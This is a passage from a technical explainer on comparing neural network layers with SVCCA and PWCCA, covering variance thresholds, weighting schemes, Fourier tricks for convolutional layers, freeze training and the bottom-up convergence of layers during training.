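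Because SVCCA drops low-variance directions first, it is invariant to fewer invertible linear maps than CCA. Rotating a layer, or rescaling all of it by the same factor, doesn't change the score. Kornblith and colleagues point out that other invertible maps preserve the score only if the retained subspace stays the same. Raghu and colleagues saw an example of the score changing with batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel separately. Plain CCA would give a batch normalisation layer and the layer before it a similarity of exactly 1, but SVCCA gave slightly less because the rescaling changes which directions make up the top 99% of the variance.

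### Why remove directions at all?

Raghu and colleagues justify the SVD step with an example of three layers, A, B and C. B and C each have 200 directions and share 50 of them with A. The other 150 are noise in B but useful in C, yet plain CCA rates B and C as equally similar to A. If the noise has low variance, SVD reduces B to the 50 shared directions and keeps all 200 in C, which reveals the difference.

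The SVCCA score is still 1 in both cases, so it does not reveal the difference. Only the numbers of retained directions, 50 and 200, distinguish the two cases, so reporting the score without them omits the information that the SVD step was meant to supply. Dividing by the larger number would give 1 for B and 0.25 for C, but Raghu and colleagues do not define the score that way.

The noise also has to be very weak. Suppose A's 50 dimensions all vary equally in B. For the cut to remove the 150 noise dimensions, they must together carry at most 1% of B's variance, so each can have a standard deviation of only about 6% of that of a shared dimension. The cut would keep stronger noise, and it would remove a useful dimension this weak even if the next layer used it.

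SVCCA depends on the assumption that low-variance directions in trained networks are mostly noise. Raghu and colleagues hold that many of them are, but the tutorial accompanying their code calls SVCCA a heuristic and warns that the assumption may fail in some settings, such as with saturating nonlinearities (functions whose output levels off for large inputs).

### Two meanings of 99%

The main text of the SVCCA paper sets the threshold at 99% of the variance, which means adding up squared singular values. But the appendix describes keeping directions until the sum of the unsquared singular values reaches 99% of the total.

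In the running example, the appendix's rule gives the first direction a share of 10/11, or 91%, so both directions stay and the score is 0.80 instead of 1.0.

The variance rule squares the singular values, which increases the share of the strongest directions, so the appendix's rule never keeps fewer directions and can keep far more. In a made-up layer of 500 neurons whose singular values fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the variance rule keeps 54 directions. The appendix's rule keeps 468, so SVCCA is close to plain CCA.

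The released code does not establish which rule the researchers used. The main script in Google's repository, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), computes CCA, and the tutorials show how to add the SVD step. *Introduction*, notebook.community's copy of the first tutorial, uses two networks trained separately on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It divides the sum of the 20 largest singular values by the sum of all 500, gets 0.51, and labels the result the fraction of variance explained, leaving the values unsquared as the appendix's rule does. But to compute SVCCA, the tutorial keeps 20 directions per layer instead of applying either version of the 99% rule.

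The same code also has a threshold on correlations, which is easy to confuse with these thresholds on variance. By default, its CCA function averages only the largest canonical correlations, stopping once they make up 98% of the sum of all the correlations. For correlations of 1, 1, 0 and 0, it would return a mean of 1, whereas mean CCA is defined as the average of all four, which is 0.5. The tutorial avoids this problem by averaging the full list.

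The tutorial shows how much the choice of directions matters. It compares the two networks' second hidden layers, which have 500 neurons each, on 10,000 test images. It also repeats every calculation with random numbers in place of activations.

| Method | MNIST networks | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 canonical correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the 20 largest canonical correlations | 0.96 | 0.41 |
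| SVCCA with 20 directions per layer | 0.73 | 0.04 |

Averaging the 20 largest correlations inflates the score because it selects directions for how well they agree, so even random data scores 0.41. SVCCA instead selects directions by their variance within each layer before comparing the layers, so random data scores close to zero. The SVD step has this advantage whether or not the directions it discards are noise.

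### Other cuts and other averages

Some later researchers have changed which directions they keep and how they average the correlations, but still call the method SVCCA. Wu and colleagues follow the original method and keep 99% of the variance. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) study comparisons between networks and brain recordings in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. They keep the top ten components of each layer, however much variance these explain, and average the squared correlations. Fixing the number of components removes the ambiguity about variance and ensures that every score averages over the same number of directions. But ten components might explain nearly all the variance in one layer and only half in another.

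Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, replace the average with a sum. They compare attention heads, the components of a language model that let each word draw on other words in the text, and link the most similar pairs into a network. Their score is

$$S(X, Y) = \sum_i \operatorname{artanh}(\tilde\rho_i) = \frac12 \sum_i \log \frac{1 + \tilde\rho_i}{1 - \tilde\rho_i}, \qquad \tilde\rho_i = \min(\rho_i,\, 1 - \varepsilon).$$

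This function, the *Fisher z-transform*, stretches the scale near 1, so strongly correlated directions dominate the sum. It is infinite at a correlation of exactly 1, so Huang and colleagues cap each correlation at $1 - \varepsilon$, just below 1. The score can exceed 1, and it tends to be higher for heads with more retained directions.

These choices give very different numbers for the two layers of the running example:

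| Cut | Summary of the correlations | Directions per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mean | 2 | 0.80 |
| 99% of variance | Mean | 1 | 1.00 |
| 99% of summed singular values | Mean | 2 | 0.80 |
| Fixed number (here two) | Mean of squares | 2 | 0.68 |
| 99% of variance | Fisher sum, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | 1 | 3.80 |
| 99% of variance | Fisher sum, $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ | 1 | 7.25 |

An SVCCA score of 0.7 in one paper and 0.9 in another therefore doesn't show which pair of layers is more alike, unless both papers used the same variance threshold and summarized the correlations in the same way. Trying several thresholds is a sensible check, but a comparison can fail at every threshold, as it did when Kornblith and colleagues tried to match the layers of separately trained networks.

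### Convolutional layers

When Raghu and colleagues compare the same convolutional layer across networks or training times, they treat each channel as one neuron. To compare different layers, they flatten a layer with $c$ channels on an $h$ by $w$ grid into $hwc$ neurons.

Flattening makes the calculation very large. A layer with 64 channels on an 8 by 8 grid becomes 4,096 neurons, whose covariance matrix has almost 17 million entries, and early layers are often much larger. Raghu and colleagues used the *discrete Fourier transform* (DFT) to split the calculation into small pieces without approximating it. The DFT represents each channel's grid of activations as a sum of waves of different frequencies, replacing the activation at each position with the strength and phase of each wave.

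Their theorem has two assumptions:

- Every layer up to the ones under comparison is a convolution or pooling layer whose edges wrap around, so that a filter running off the right side of the image continues on the left. Shifting the image then simply shifts the activations.
- The dataset is translation invariant, which means that it contains every wrapped-around shift of each of its images.

Under these assumptions, taking a DFT of every channel makes the covariance matrix between the two layers block-diagonal, with one $c$ by $c$ block per frequency. The covariance matrix within each layer has the same structure.

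A one-dimensional image with $m$ positions shows why. Let $z_i(s)$ be the centred activation of channel $i$ at position $s$. The dataset contains every shift of every image, so the covariance of $z_i(s)$ and $z_j(t)$ depends only on the offset $t - s$, wrapping around at the edges, and can be written $g_{ij}(t - s)$. For each pair of channels, these covariances form a *circulant* matrix, in which each row is the previous one shifted by one place.

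Now let $\omega$ be the complex number $e^{2\pi \sqrt{-1}/m}$, whose powers go once around the unit circle in $m$ steps. The Fourier coefficient of channel $i$ at frequency $k$ is

$$\hat z_i(k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m} \sum_s z_i(s)\, \omega^{-ks}.$$

Substituting $r = t - s$, the covariance of $\hat z_i(k)$ and $\hat z_j(l)$ is

$$\frac1m \sum_{s,t} g_{ij}(t-s)\, \omega^{lt - ks} = \Bigl(\sum_r g_{ij}(r)\, \omega^{lr}\Bigr) \cdot \frac1m \sum_s \omega^{(l-k)s}.$$

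The last factor is 1 if $k = l$. Otherwise it is the average of points spaced evenly around a circle, which is 0. So coefficients at different frequencies are uncorrelated, and a channel's coefficient can covary only with other channels' coefficients at the same frequency. The same holds for two-dimensional images, with a transform along each axis.

The DFT is the complex counterpart of an orthogonal map, so it leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. CCA can therefore handle each frequency separately and pool the results. In the example with 64 channels, this requires 64 blocks of 64 by 64, or about 262,000 entries instead of 17 million. Raghu and colleagues estimate that computation grows as the number of neurons to the power 2.5, which would mean about 500 times less computation here. Separate processors can also work on different blocks at once.

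In practice, the assumptions hold only approximately. Image datasets don't include every shifted copy of each photograph, and many networks pad the edges of an image with zeros instead of wrapping around. To check the second assumption, Raghu and colleagues plotted the covariance matrix of one channel in a network trained on ImageNet. After the DFT, the matrix was nearly diagonal without added shifts and exactly diagonal when all shifts were included.

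The researchers later came to prefer simpler methods. *CCA for Convolutional Layers*, a copy of another of their tutorials on notebook.community, treats channels as neurons when the two grids are the same size. In its example, 1,000 images on a 16 by 16 grid give 256,000 rows for 64 channels, and dropping every second row barely changes the result. For grids of different sizes, it suggests either averaging each channel over all positions or interpolating the smaller grid to match the larger one. Averaging is the quickest option but discards all information about where in the image each channel responded.

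### What the retained directions did

If a few directions hold most of what a layer contributes, a network should still work with only those directions. Raghu and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They trained two networks from different random starts, ran SVCCA between corresponding layers, and ordered the resulting directions by importance. They then projected one network's layer onto the top $k$ directions, which removes everything outside them, and measured the network's accuracy without retraining.

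In a fully connected layer with 512 neurons, the top 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Reaching that accuracy by keeping random neurons, or the neurons with the largest activations, required many more dimensions. In the small regression network, 30 of the 200 directions were enough to produce output that looked very similar to the original.

The result supports the idea that the task doesn't require most of a layer's dimensions, but it is less surprising near the output. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and a layer connected to the ten class scores by a single set of weights can affect them along at most ten directions. SVCCA came fairly close to that number without using those weights. Both baselines consist of individual neurons, and Raghu and colleagues did not include the top principal components as a third, so the experiment can't separate the contribution of the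 CCA step from that of the SVD.

A follow-up experiment tested whether these directions merely picked out a few important neurons. After projecting a layer onto the top directions, the researchers projected it again onto the neurons that mattered most to those directions. Even with 100 neurons, accuracy was lower than with the first 20 directions. They concluded that each direction is spread over five or more neurons on average, which is consistent with the failure of neuron-by-neuron matching.

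They also used the directions to compress networks. If $h$ is a layer's list of activations on one input and $W$ is the next layer's weight matrix, the network normally computes $Wh$. The compressed version computes

$$(W P^{\mathsf T})(P h),$$

where the $k$ rows of $P$ are the retained directions, so only $k$ numbers pass between the layers. Raghu and colleagues compressed five consecutive layers near the output in this way, each to 0.35 of its original size, with hardly any loss of accuracy. The best directions came from running SVCCA between each layer and the network's own class scores, rather than between two networks.

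The SVCCA paper estimates that compressing a layer with $p$ neurons reduces it to roughly $k/p$ of its original size. This estimate is too low if the network has to store both $WP^{\mathsf T}$ and $P$. For a square weight matrix, the two together have $2k/p$ times as many entries as $W$, so a compression to 0.35 would save about 30% of the weights instead of 65%.

In the last of these experiments, Raghu and colleagues used a *residual network*, a deep network with shortcuts that carry activations past some of its layers, trained on ImageNet. With the DFT method, they computed the CCA similarity between each layer and the network's raw score for one class at a time. The five classes were fire truck, two breeds of terrier, and the similar-looking husky and Eskimo dog. Similarity to the fire truck score rose in layers much closer to the input than similarity to any of the dog scores did. The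 curves for the two terriers almost coincided, as did those for the husky and the Eskimo dog.

A class score is a single column of numbers, so CCA here reduces to a regression, and each curve shows how well a weighted sum of a layer's activations can predict that score. Fire trucks are apparently easy to pick out from fairly simple features, while telling dog breeds apart takes more layers. The curves run from input to output in a trained network, not over training time, so they don't show the network learning fire trucks faster, which is how Raghu described the result. The near-identical curves within each pair are also weaker evidence than they seem, because if two breeds are so alike that their scores rise and fall together across images, any layer that predicts one score will predict the other about as well.

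## PWCCA: weighting each correlation by its share of the layer

SVCCA counts a direction fully or not at all, so its score can jump when a small change in variance moves a direction across the threshold. Morcos and colleagues replaced the threshold with weights. PWCCA averages all the canonical correlations, giving more weight to those whose canonical variables account for more of the layer's activations. They got the idea from watching how canonical correlations change during training.

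### Directions that settle early and directions that don't

Morcos and colleagues used CCA to compare a layer at points throughout training with the same layer at the end. They tested convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and recurrent networks trained to predict the next word in two standard text collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. In each case, performance came close to its final level while many of the canonical correlations were still changing. The networks evidently did not need the directions behind those correlations to be in their final form, so the researchers suspected that these directions were noise.

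To test this, Morcos and colleagues ran CCA between a layer early in training and the same layer halfway through. They took the 100 directions with the highest correlations, which had already settled, and the 100 with the lowest, which had not. They then compared each group with the layer at other points in training. The top 100 remained stable, while the bottom 100 quickly became uncorrelated. They interpret the first group as signal and the second as noise.

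Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the groups. Directions that agree at an early point and at the halfway point will probably agree in between as well, and they attribute a sudden jump in the bottom group's curve at the halfway point to the selection. The second half of training is more informative because the selection did not force the top 100 to stay stable there.

Stable directions are also not necessarily important ones. One could test this directly by removing the unstable directions and checking whether the network still performs as well. In the published NIPS 2018 reviews, one reviewer noted that the paper does not explore how the stability of these directions relates to their importance or to generalisation, and suggested this for a follow-up.

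PWCCA weights each canonical variable by how much of a layer's activations it accounts for at a single point in training, so it does not measure stability either. Morcos and colleagues hypothesize that variables with a larger share are more important. Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021) point out in *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* that weighting by share is simpler than tracking each variable's stability over training.

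### The algorithm

Let $x_j$ be the column of activations for neuron $j$ of layer $X$, and let $h_i = Xa_i$ be the $i$-th canonical variable of that layer. PWCCA adds four steps after CCA.

1. Rescale the $h_i$ to length 1 and make them exactly perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each vector its overlap with the earlier ones. Canonical variables are perpendicular in theory, so this only corrects rounding errors.
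2. For each $h_i$, add up the sizes of its dot products with all the neurons:
$$\tilde\alpha_i = \sum_j |h_i^{\mathsf T} x_j|.$$
3. Divide by the total to get weights that sum to 1: $\alpha_i = \tilde\alpha_i / \sum_k \tilde\alpha_k$.
4. Take the weighted mean of the canonical correlations:
$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X, Y) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \rho_i.$$

Because $h_i$ has length 1, each $|h_i^{\mathsf T} x_j|$ is the length of the part of neuron $j$'s activations that lies along $h_i$.

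In the running example, layer $X$ has neurons $10e_1$ and $e_2$, the canonical variables are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the correlations are 1 and 0.6. The dot products give $\tilde\alpha_1 = 10$ and $\tilde\alpha_2 = 1$, so the weights are 10/11 and 1/11, and

$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \tfrac{10}{11} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{11} \times 0.6 = 0.964.$$

Mean CCA gives 0.80 for the same layers, and SVCCA gives 1.0.

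Because PWCCA has no threshold for a direction to cross, it changes by only 0.0003 when $x_2$ and $y_2$ both grow by 1%, whereas SVCCA fell from 1.0 to 0.80. PWCCA is also less sensitive than mean CCA to small errors in faint directions. With $x_2$ as small as $0.1e_2$, an error of $0.1e_3$ moved mean CCA to 0.99 or 0.57, depending on the error's sign, while PWCCA gives 0.9999 or 0.988.

Each direction's weight scales with its standard deviation rather than its variance. Neuron $x_2$ accounts for about 1% of the variance of $X$ but gets 9% of the weight. Many low-variance directions can therefore lower the score even when their combined variance is small.

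### Does weighting replace the cut?

Another NIPS reviewer called PWCCA the weakest point of the paper and asked whether uninformative directions still need less weight once SVD has removed the noise directions. One answer is that SVCCA gives equal weight to all the directions it retains, however much they differ in variance. Another is that PWCCA doesn't require choosing a threshold. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), a thesis that compares the layers of speech models with properties of speech, uses PWCCA because it is robust and has no extra settings.

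Besides weighting the correlations, Morcos and colleagues applied a threshold to remove low-variance noise when they compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones.

Published PWCCA scores don't all use the same weights, either. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, set each weight to the sum of the absolute values of the canonical variable over the inputs,

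$$\tilde\alpha_i = \sum_{m=1}^n |(h_i)_m|,$$

and state that this follows the original implementation. The neurons $x_j$ do not appear in this formula, so the result depends on how one scales the canonical variables. If they all have variance 1, as in the usual definition of CCA, both weights in the running example are equal and the score is 0.80, the same as mean CCA. If instead each list of neuron weights $a_i$ has length 1, the canonical variables are $10e_1$ and $e_2$, and the score is 0.964 again.

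### A test with artificial layers

Morcos and colleagues also tested the weighting on artificial data, where they could control how much two layers shared. Each layer had 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. In the first layer, between 20 and 199 neurons carried a random signal with standard deviation 1, and the rest carried weaker random noise. The second layer contained a randomly rotated copy of the same signal and new noise.

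As the number of signal dimensions shrank, mean CCA fell sharply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA stayed largely steady. The researchers conclude that the plain mean underestimates the shared structure, but whether it does depends on what the score is for. If two layers share 20 of their 200 dimensions, a low score is a fair measure of how many they share, and it is too low only if the noise should not count.

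The description of the data also suggests that PWCCA's steadiness has limits. It gives the noise as $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.1)$. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, a rough calculation gives these scores, which include the small correlations that unrelated noise shows by chance:

| Signal neurons | Noise neurons | Mean CCA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 180 | 0.33 | just under 0.5 |

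With 20 signal neurons, the noise carries only 8% of the variance but receives about 70% of the weight in PWCCA, because there are so many noise directions. SVCCA can remove all the noise only if the noise carries less than 1% of the variance, which here requires about 100 signal neurons. With fewer, it keeps some noise directions and counts each as much as a signal direction.

The test and PWCCA both assume that noise has low variance. Morcos and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that engineers can compress networks by deleting their smallest weights, but a small weight is not the same as a low-variance direction of activation.

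If the assumption fails, weighting can make the comparison worse. Suppose the neurons of $X$ in the running example were $e_1$ and $10e_2$, so that the less correlated pair had the larger activations. The weights would then be 1/11 and 10/11, and PWCCA would be 0.636, well below mean CCA's 0.80. The lower score is right only if $e_2$ is signal rather than noise, and we can't tell which it is from the activations alone.

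### The link to linear regression

PWCCA resembles a much older quantity. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products and the correlations turns it into the fraction of the variance in $X$ that a linear regression on $Y$ explains:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{LR}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i'\, \rho_i^2}{\sum_i \alpha_i'}, \qquad \alpha_i' = \sum_j (h_i^{\mathsf T} x_j)^2.$$

The proof is short when $X$ is the narrower layer. Its canonical variables then form an orthonormal basis for the layer, so each neuron is a weighted sum of them:

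$$x_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\, h_i, \qquad c_{ij} = h_i^{\mathsf T} x_j.$$

Let $g_i$ be the canonical variable of $Y$ that pairs with $h_i$, also scaled to length 1. The best linear prediction of $h_i$ from $Y$ is $\rho_i g_i$, so the best prediction of the neuron is

$$\hat x_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\, \rho_i\, g_i.$$

The $g_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so the squared length of $\hat x_j$ is $\sum_i c_{ij}^2 \rho_i^2$ and the squared length of $x_j$ is $\sum_i c_{ij}^2$. Summing each over all neurons and dividing the first total by the second gives the formula.

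In the running example, $\alpha_1' = 100$ and $\alpha_2' = 1$, so

$$R^2_{\mathrm{LR}} = \frac{100 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.36}{101} = 0.994.$$

A regression on $Y$ thus explains 99.4% of the variance in $X$. It fits $x_2$ poorly, but $x_2$ varies so little that this barely affects the total. PWCCA's score of 0.964 has no equally simple interpretation. Squaring also gives low-variance directions less influence. Here $x_2$ gets 1/101 of the weight, compared with 1/11 in PWCCA.

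### The score depends on which layer supplies the weights

PWCCA takes its weights from only one layer. Suppose $X$ still has the neurons $10e_1$ and $e_2$, but $Y$ now has the neurons $e_1$ and $10(0.6e_2 + 0.8e_3)$. Rescaling the neurons of $Y$ doesn't change the canonical correlations, which remain 1 and 0.6. But $e_1$, the direction that the layers share exactly, is now strong in $X$ and weak in $Y$.

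| Layer that supplies the weights | Weight of $\rho_1 = 1$ | Weight of $\rho_2 = 0.6$ | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | 10/11 | 1/11 | 0.964 |
| $Y$ | 1/11 | 10/11 | 0.636 |

Both scores are correct. The first measures how well $Y$ matches the strong directions of $X$, and the second measures how well $X$ matches the strong directions of $Y$. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry in a footnote, where they call 1 minus PWCCA a pseudo-distance because a true distance is the same in both directions.

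Accounts differ on which layer the original code takes the weights from. The paper's formula uses the first layer. According to *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, the implementation uses the layer with fewer dimensions. Miranda and colleagues infer from the code that it uses the layer from which SVD would remove fewer values. For two layers of equal width, the last two rules select different layers, because the layer that loses fewer values keeps more dimensions. A paper that reports PWCCA should therefore state which layer its weights came from.

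When Kornblith and colleagues needed a symmetric score, they computed PWCCA in both directions and added the results. In the example above, the two scores average 0.80, which happens to equal mean CCA. Kornblith and colleagues prefer linear CKA partly because its formula includes the variance of both layers, so a matching direction contributes much to the score only if it explains a lot of the variance in both.

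Whichever layer the weights come from, PWCCA still can't distinguish Raghu and colleagues' noise-padded layer B from the useful layer C. Every canonical correlation with A is 1 in both cases, so any weighted average is also 1.

### The score depends on the neuron axes

Rotating a layer doesn't change its canonical correlations, its variance or the distances between inputs, but it can change the PWCCA score. Suppose the correlations are again 1 and 0.6, for the directions $e_1$ and $e_2$, but the neurons of $X$ are $e_1$ and $e_1 + e_2$. The direction $e_1$ has a dot product of 1 with each neuron, and $e_2$ has dot products of 0 and 1. The weights are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, and the score is 0.867.

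Rotating this layer by 45° gives the neurons $(2e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $e_2/\sqrt2$. The dot products for each direction now add up to $\sqrt2$, so the weights are equal and the score is 0.80.

| Neurons of $X$ | $\tilde\alpha_1$ | $\tilde\alpha_2$ | PWCCA | $R^2_{\mathrm{LR}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ and $e_1 + e_2$ | 2 | 1 | 0.867 | 0.787 |
| The same, rotated by 45° | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 0.787 |

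The regression score stays the same because a rotation preserves the sum of the squared dot products. It doesn't preserve the sum of their absolute values, which is larger when a direction is spread over many neurons. In a layer with $p$ neurons, a direction spread evenly over all of them gets $\sqrt p$ times the weight of one that carries the same variance in a single neuron. For 512 neurons, that is a factor of almost 23.

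The preference for spread-out directions looks like a side effect of using absolute values. Morcos and colleagues do not argue that these directions matter more, though treating neurons as special might be justified because a network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

Reordering the neurons does not change the PWCCA score, because it only changes the order of the terms in each sum. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists PWCCA as sensitive to reordering, which contradicts the formula they give.

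When correlations are tied, the PWCCA score also depends on the software's arbitrary choice between equally good solutions. Suppose a layer has the neurons $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, with canonical correlations of 1, 1 and 0. The first two canonical variables could be $e_1$ and $e_2$, or any rotation of them within the same plane. With $e_1$ and $e_2$, all three weights are equal and PWCCA is 0.667. With the pair rotated by 45°, PWCCA is 0.739. Exact ties are rare in real data, except where layers share several directions perfectly, as they do in the artificial test.

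### Bartlett's test, the alternative

Morcos and colleagues considered another way to separate signal from noise: estimate how many canonical correlations are statistically significant, and average only those. Bartlett's test, which dates from 1941, does this by testing whether all the correlations after the first $k$ could be due to chance. Its statistic is

$$T_k = -\Bigl(n - k - \tfrac12(p_1 + p_2 + 1) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\rho_i^2}\Bigr)\, \log \prod_{i=k+1}^{p_1} (1 - \rho_i^2).$$

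If the remaining correlations reflect only normally distributed noise, $T_k$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(p_1 - k)(p_2 - k)$ degrees of freedom. A researcher starts at $k = 0$ and increases $k$ until $T_k$ is no longer surprisingly large for that distribution.

The researchers left the test to future work because repeating it for each $k$ takes a lot of computation. This may not be a serious obstacle, since one run of CCA gives all the correlations, and computing each $T_k$ then requires only a short sum.

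A better reason for choosing weights is that a correlation can be statistically significant even when its direction matters little to the layer. Suppose the running example had 1,000 inputs but the same correlations of 1 and 0.6. For $k = 1$, the test statistic would be about 445, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The test would keep both correlations, and their average would be 0.80, however faint the second direction was. The test does, however, take the number of inputs into account. PWCCA's weights do not, so a correlation that arose by chance in a high-variance direction gets a large weight.

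## What the methods found about the order in which layers learn

Within a single layer, some directions settle early in training while others keep changing. Raghu and colleagues found a similar difference between whole layers, with those near the input mostly reaching their final representation before those near the output. This pattern is called *bottom-up convergence*. Most later measurements agree with it, including several on language models, but there are exceptions. Part of the pattern also comes from how researchers measure it.

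### Comparing checkpoints with the finished network

The measurement needs only one training run. Researchers save copies of the network, called *checkpoints*, as training proceeds. They then feed the same inputs to every checkpoint and to the finished network. If $X_i(t)$ is the activation matrix of layer $i$ at training step $t$, and $T$ is the last step, the score is

$$s_{ij}(t) = \mathrm{SVCCA}\bigl(X_i(t),\, X_j(T)\bigr).$$

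Raghu and colleagues computed this for every pair of layers and drew the results for each checkpoint as a square heat map. The diagonal entries, $s_{ii}(t)$, compare each layer with its own final state. They all equal 1 at the end of training, when each layer is being compared with itself, so the useful information is how early each one rises.

The experiments used two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One was a convolutional network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers before the output, and the other was a residual network with three groups of ten blocks. In both, layers closer to the input approached their final states earlier, but the very top layers didn't fit this pattern, probably because the labels determine what the top of the network must produce. Once a network classifies most images correctly, its ten class scores have to resemble the final ones, whichever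 features the lower layers use.

The heat maps for the residual network also contain stripes, because many of its layers are very similar to earlier ones. Its shortcuts add each block's input to its output, so the block's activations include a copy of its input. This also makes it harder to tell when each layer settles, because a later layer can look settled when most of its activations come from an earlier layer that has settled.

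### Freeze training

If the lower layers finish learning early, updating them until the end of training wastes computation. Raghu and colleagues therefore proposed *freeze training*, which fixes the weights of one layer after another, starting from the input. In a convolutional network with $L$ layers, layer $i$ stops learning after a fraction $i/L$ of the training time. In the residual network, whole blocks freeze on the same linear schedule.

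Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the activations, and a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. The forward pass still has to run through frozen layers, because the layers above depend on their output. The backward pass can skip a frozen layer if every layer below it is frozen too. Otherwise, gradients still have to pass through it to reach the trainable layers below, so freezing from the input upwards saves the most computation.

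The SVCCA paper doesn't report how much computation freeze training saves overall, but a rough estimate is possible. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, or two-thirds of the total. If the network has ten layers that each require the same amount of computation, an average of 45% of it is frozen over the whole run, so freeze training would save about 30% of the computation.

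Raghu and colleagues also found that freezing improved accuracy on new images, in curves averaged over ten runs. They compare the effect to early stopping, which ends training before a network starts to fit the quirks of its training data, except that each layer stops at a different time. If that's right, the improvement is weak evidence that the frozen layers had finished learning, because early stopping can help by interrupting learning. They also set the freezing schedule in advance rather than deriving it from the SVCCA scores. Freezing the layers in a different order would have better tested whether the order matters.

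Later work confirms that freezing layers saves computation, but not that it improves accuracy. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared normal training with FreezeOut, a progressive freezing method from 2017, both on networks trained from scratch and on networks *fine-tuned* on a second dataset after training on a first.

| Network and data | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, FreezeOut | Computation saved |
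|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, from scratch | 74.62% | 73.76% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, from scratch | 64.89% | 64.08% | 28% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 then CIFAR-10 | 93.07% | 92.91% | 38% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet then CIFAR-100 | 82.60% | 82.35% | 33% |
| DeiT (a transformer), ImageNet then CIFAR-100 | 89.00% | 88.62% | 33% |

Freezing lowered accuracy in all five cases, by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points in training from scratch and by 0.2 to 0.4 points in fine-tuning. This suggests that lower layers trained from scratch still have a little to learn when the schedule freezes them, though it doesn't refute the original result, because the networks and schedules differ from those of Raghu and colleagues. Freezing probably lowers accuracy less in fine-tuning because the lower layers start out trained.

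Yang and colleagues also tried to avoid the forward pass through the frozen layers by storing their outputs on disk. This raised the saving when training from scratch to 28% for ResNet-32 and 42% for ResNet-50, but accuracy fell a little further, to 73.61% and 63.42%. Storage is a serious obstacle because the output of ResNet-50's first residual block takes up 21.3 times as much space as the input image. They compressed the stored outputs, but decompressing them slowed training.

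Large language models usually have their layers divided among several processors, and *Balanced and Elastic End-to-end Training of Dynamic LLMs* (2025) points out that freezing the early layers leaves some processors with much less work than others. When a trained model receives further training on new text, the advice to freeze early layers can reverse to freezing the deep layers and training the shallow ones, as the title of *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) indicates. This is consistent with bottom-up convergence, because the layers that settle first in a new model need not be the ones that should stay fixed when an existing model learns something else.

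### Recurrent language models

Raghu and colleagues found the same bottom-up order in a stacked *LSTM* (long short-term memory network) trained on Penn Treebank. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes text one word at a time. Morcos and colleagues then used PWCCA on LSTMs and found that the early layers converged first in shallow networks trained on Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, and in a deeper network trained on WikiText-2.

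For the deeper network, the result changed noticeably when Morcos and colleagues replaced the weighted mean with the plain mean. They conclude that the weighted mean shows the pattern much more accurately. On its own, this argument is circular, because it treats the score that shows the expected pattern most clearly as the most accurate one. But they also tried cosine and Euclidean distance, which compare activations directly without searching for the best linear combinations. Direct comparison is reasonable within a single training run, since neuron 7 at a checkpoint is the same neuron at the end. Both distances also gave a bottom-up order, though less clearly. These results are good evidence for the order, but they don't establish how large the gaps between layers are.

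In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) found that the lower layer of a two-layer LSTM converged slightly after the upper one, an exception to the pattern of lower layers converging first. They trained the network for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on 227 million words of English Wikipedia, and after every epoch they compared each layer with its final state.

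They suggest that the difference may come from their much larger training set, which gives the model plenty of data even in the early epochs. Any head start in the lower layer could therefore have ended before the first measurement, but this doesn't explain why the upper layer finished first. That may be because the upper layer of a two-layer network is also the top layer, directly below the word predictions. Raghu and colleagues had already found that the top layers of image classifiers are an exception to the pattern of lower layers finishing first.

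Saphra and Lopez also used SVCCA to study what the layers were learning. They trained separate networks, called taggers, to predict a property of the next word, such as its part of speech or its topic (which of 100 Wikipedia articles it came from). They then compared the language model at each epoch with the finished taggers. The model's recurrent layers were most similar to the tagger for broad parts of speech and least similar to the topic tagger. Similarity to the topic tagger also took longest to stabilise.

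In the lower recurrent layer, similarity to every tagger fell at first and rose later. Saphra and Lopez think the layer begins with simple features useful for many language tasks and then replaces them with more specialised ones. If so, a layer may learn one kind of information early and another late, rather than simply moving closer to its final state.

The topic result needs some caution because the language model was less similar to the real topic tagger than to a baseline tagger trained on shuffled labels. A low score of this kind can't show how much topic information the language model encodes. The curves do show that similarity to the topic tagger kept rising after similarity to the part-of-speech tagger had levelled off.

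### How the training objective changes the layers

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) uses "bottom-up" to describe how representations change from the lowest layer to the highest in trained networks, rather than how they change during training. A *transformer* keeps a representation of each word, or token, and updates it at every layer using information from the other tokens.

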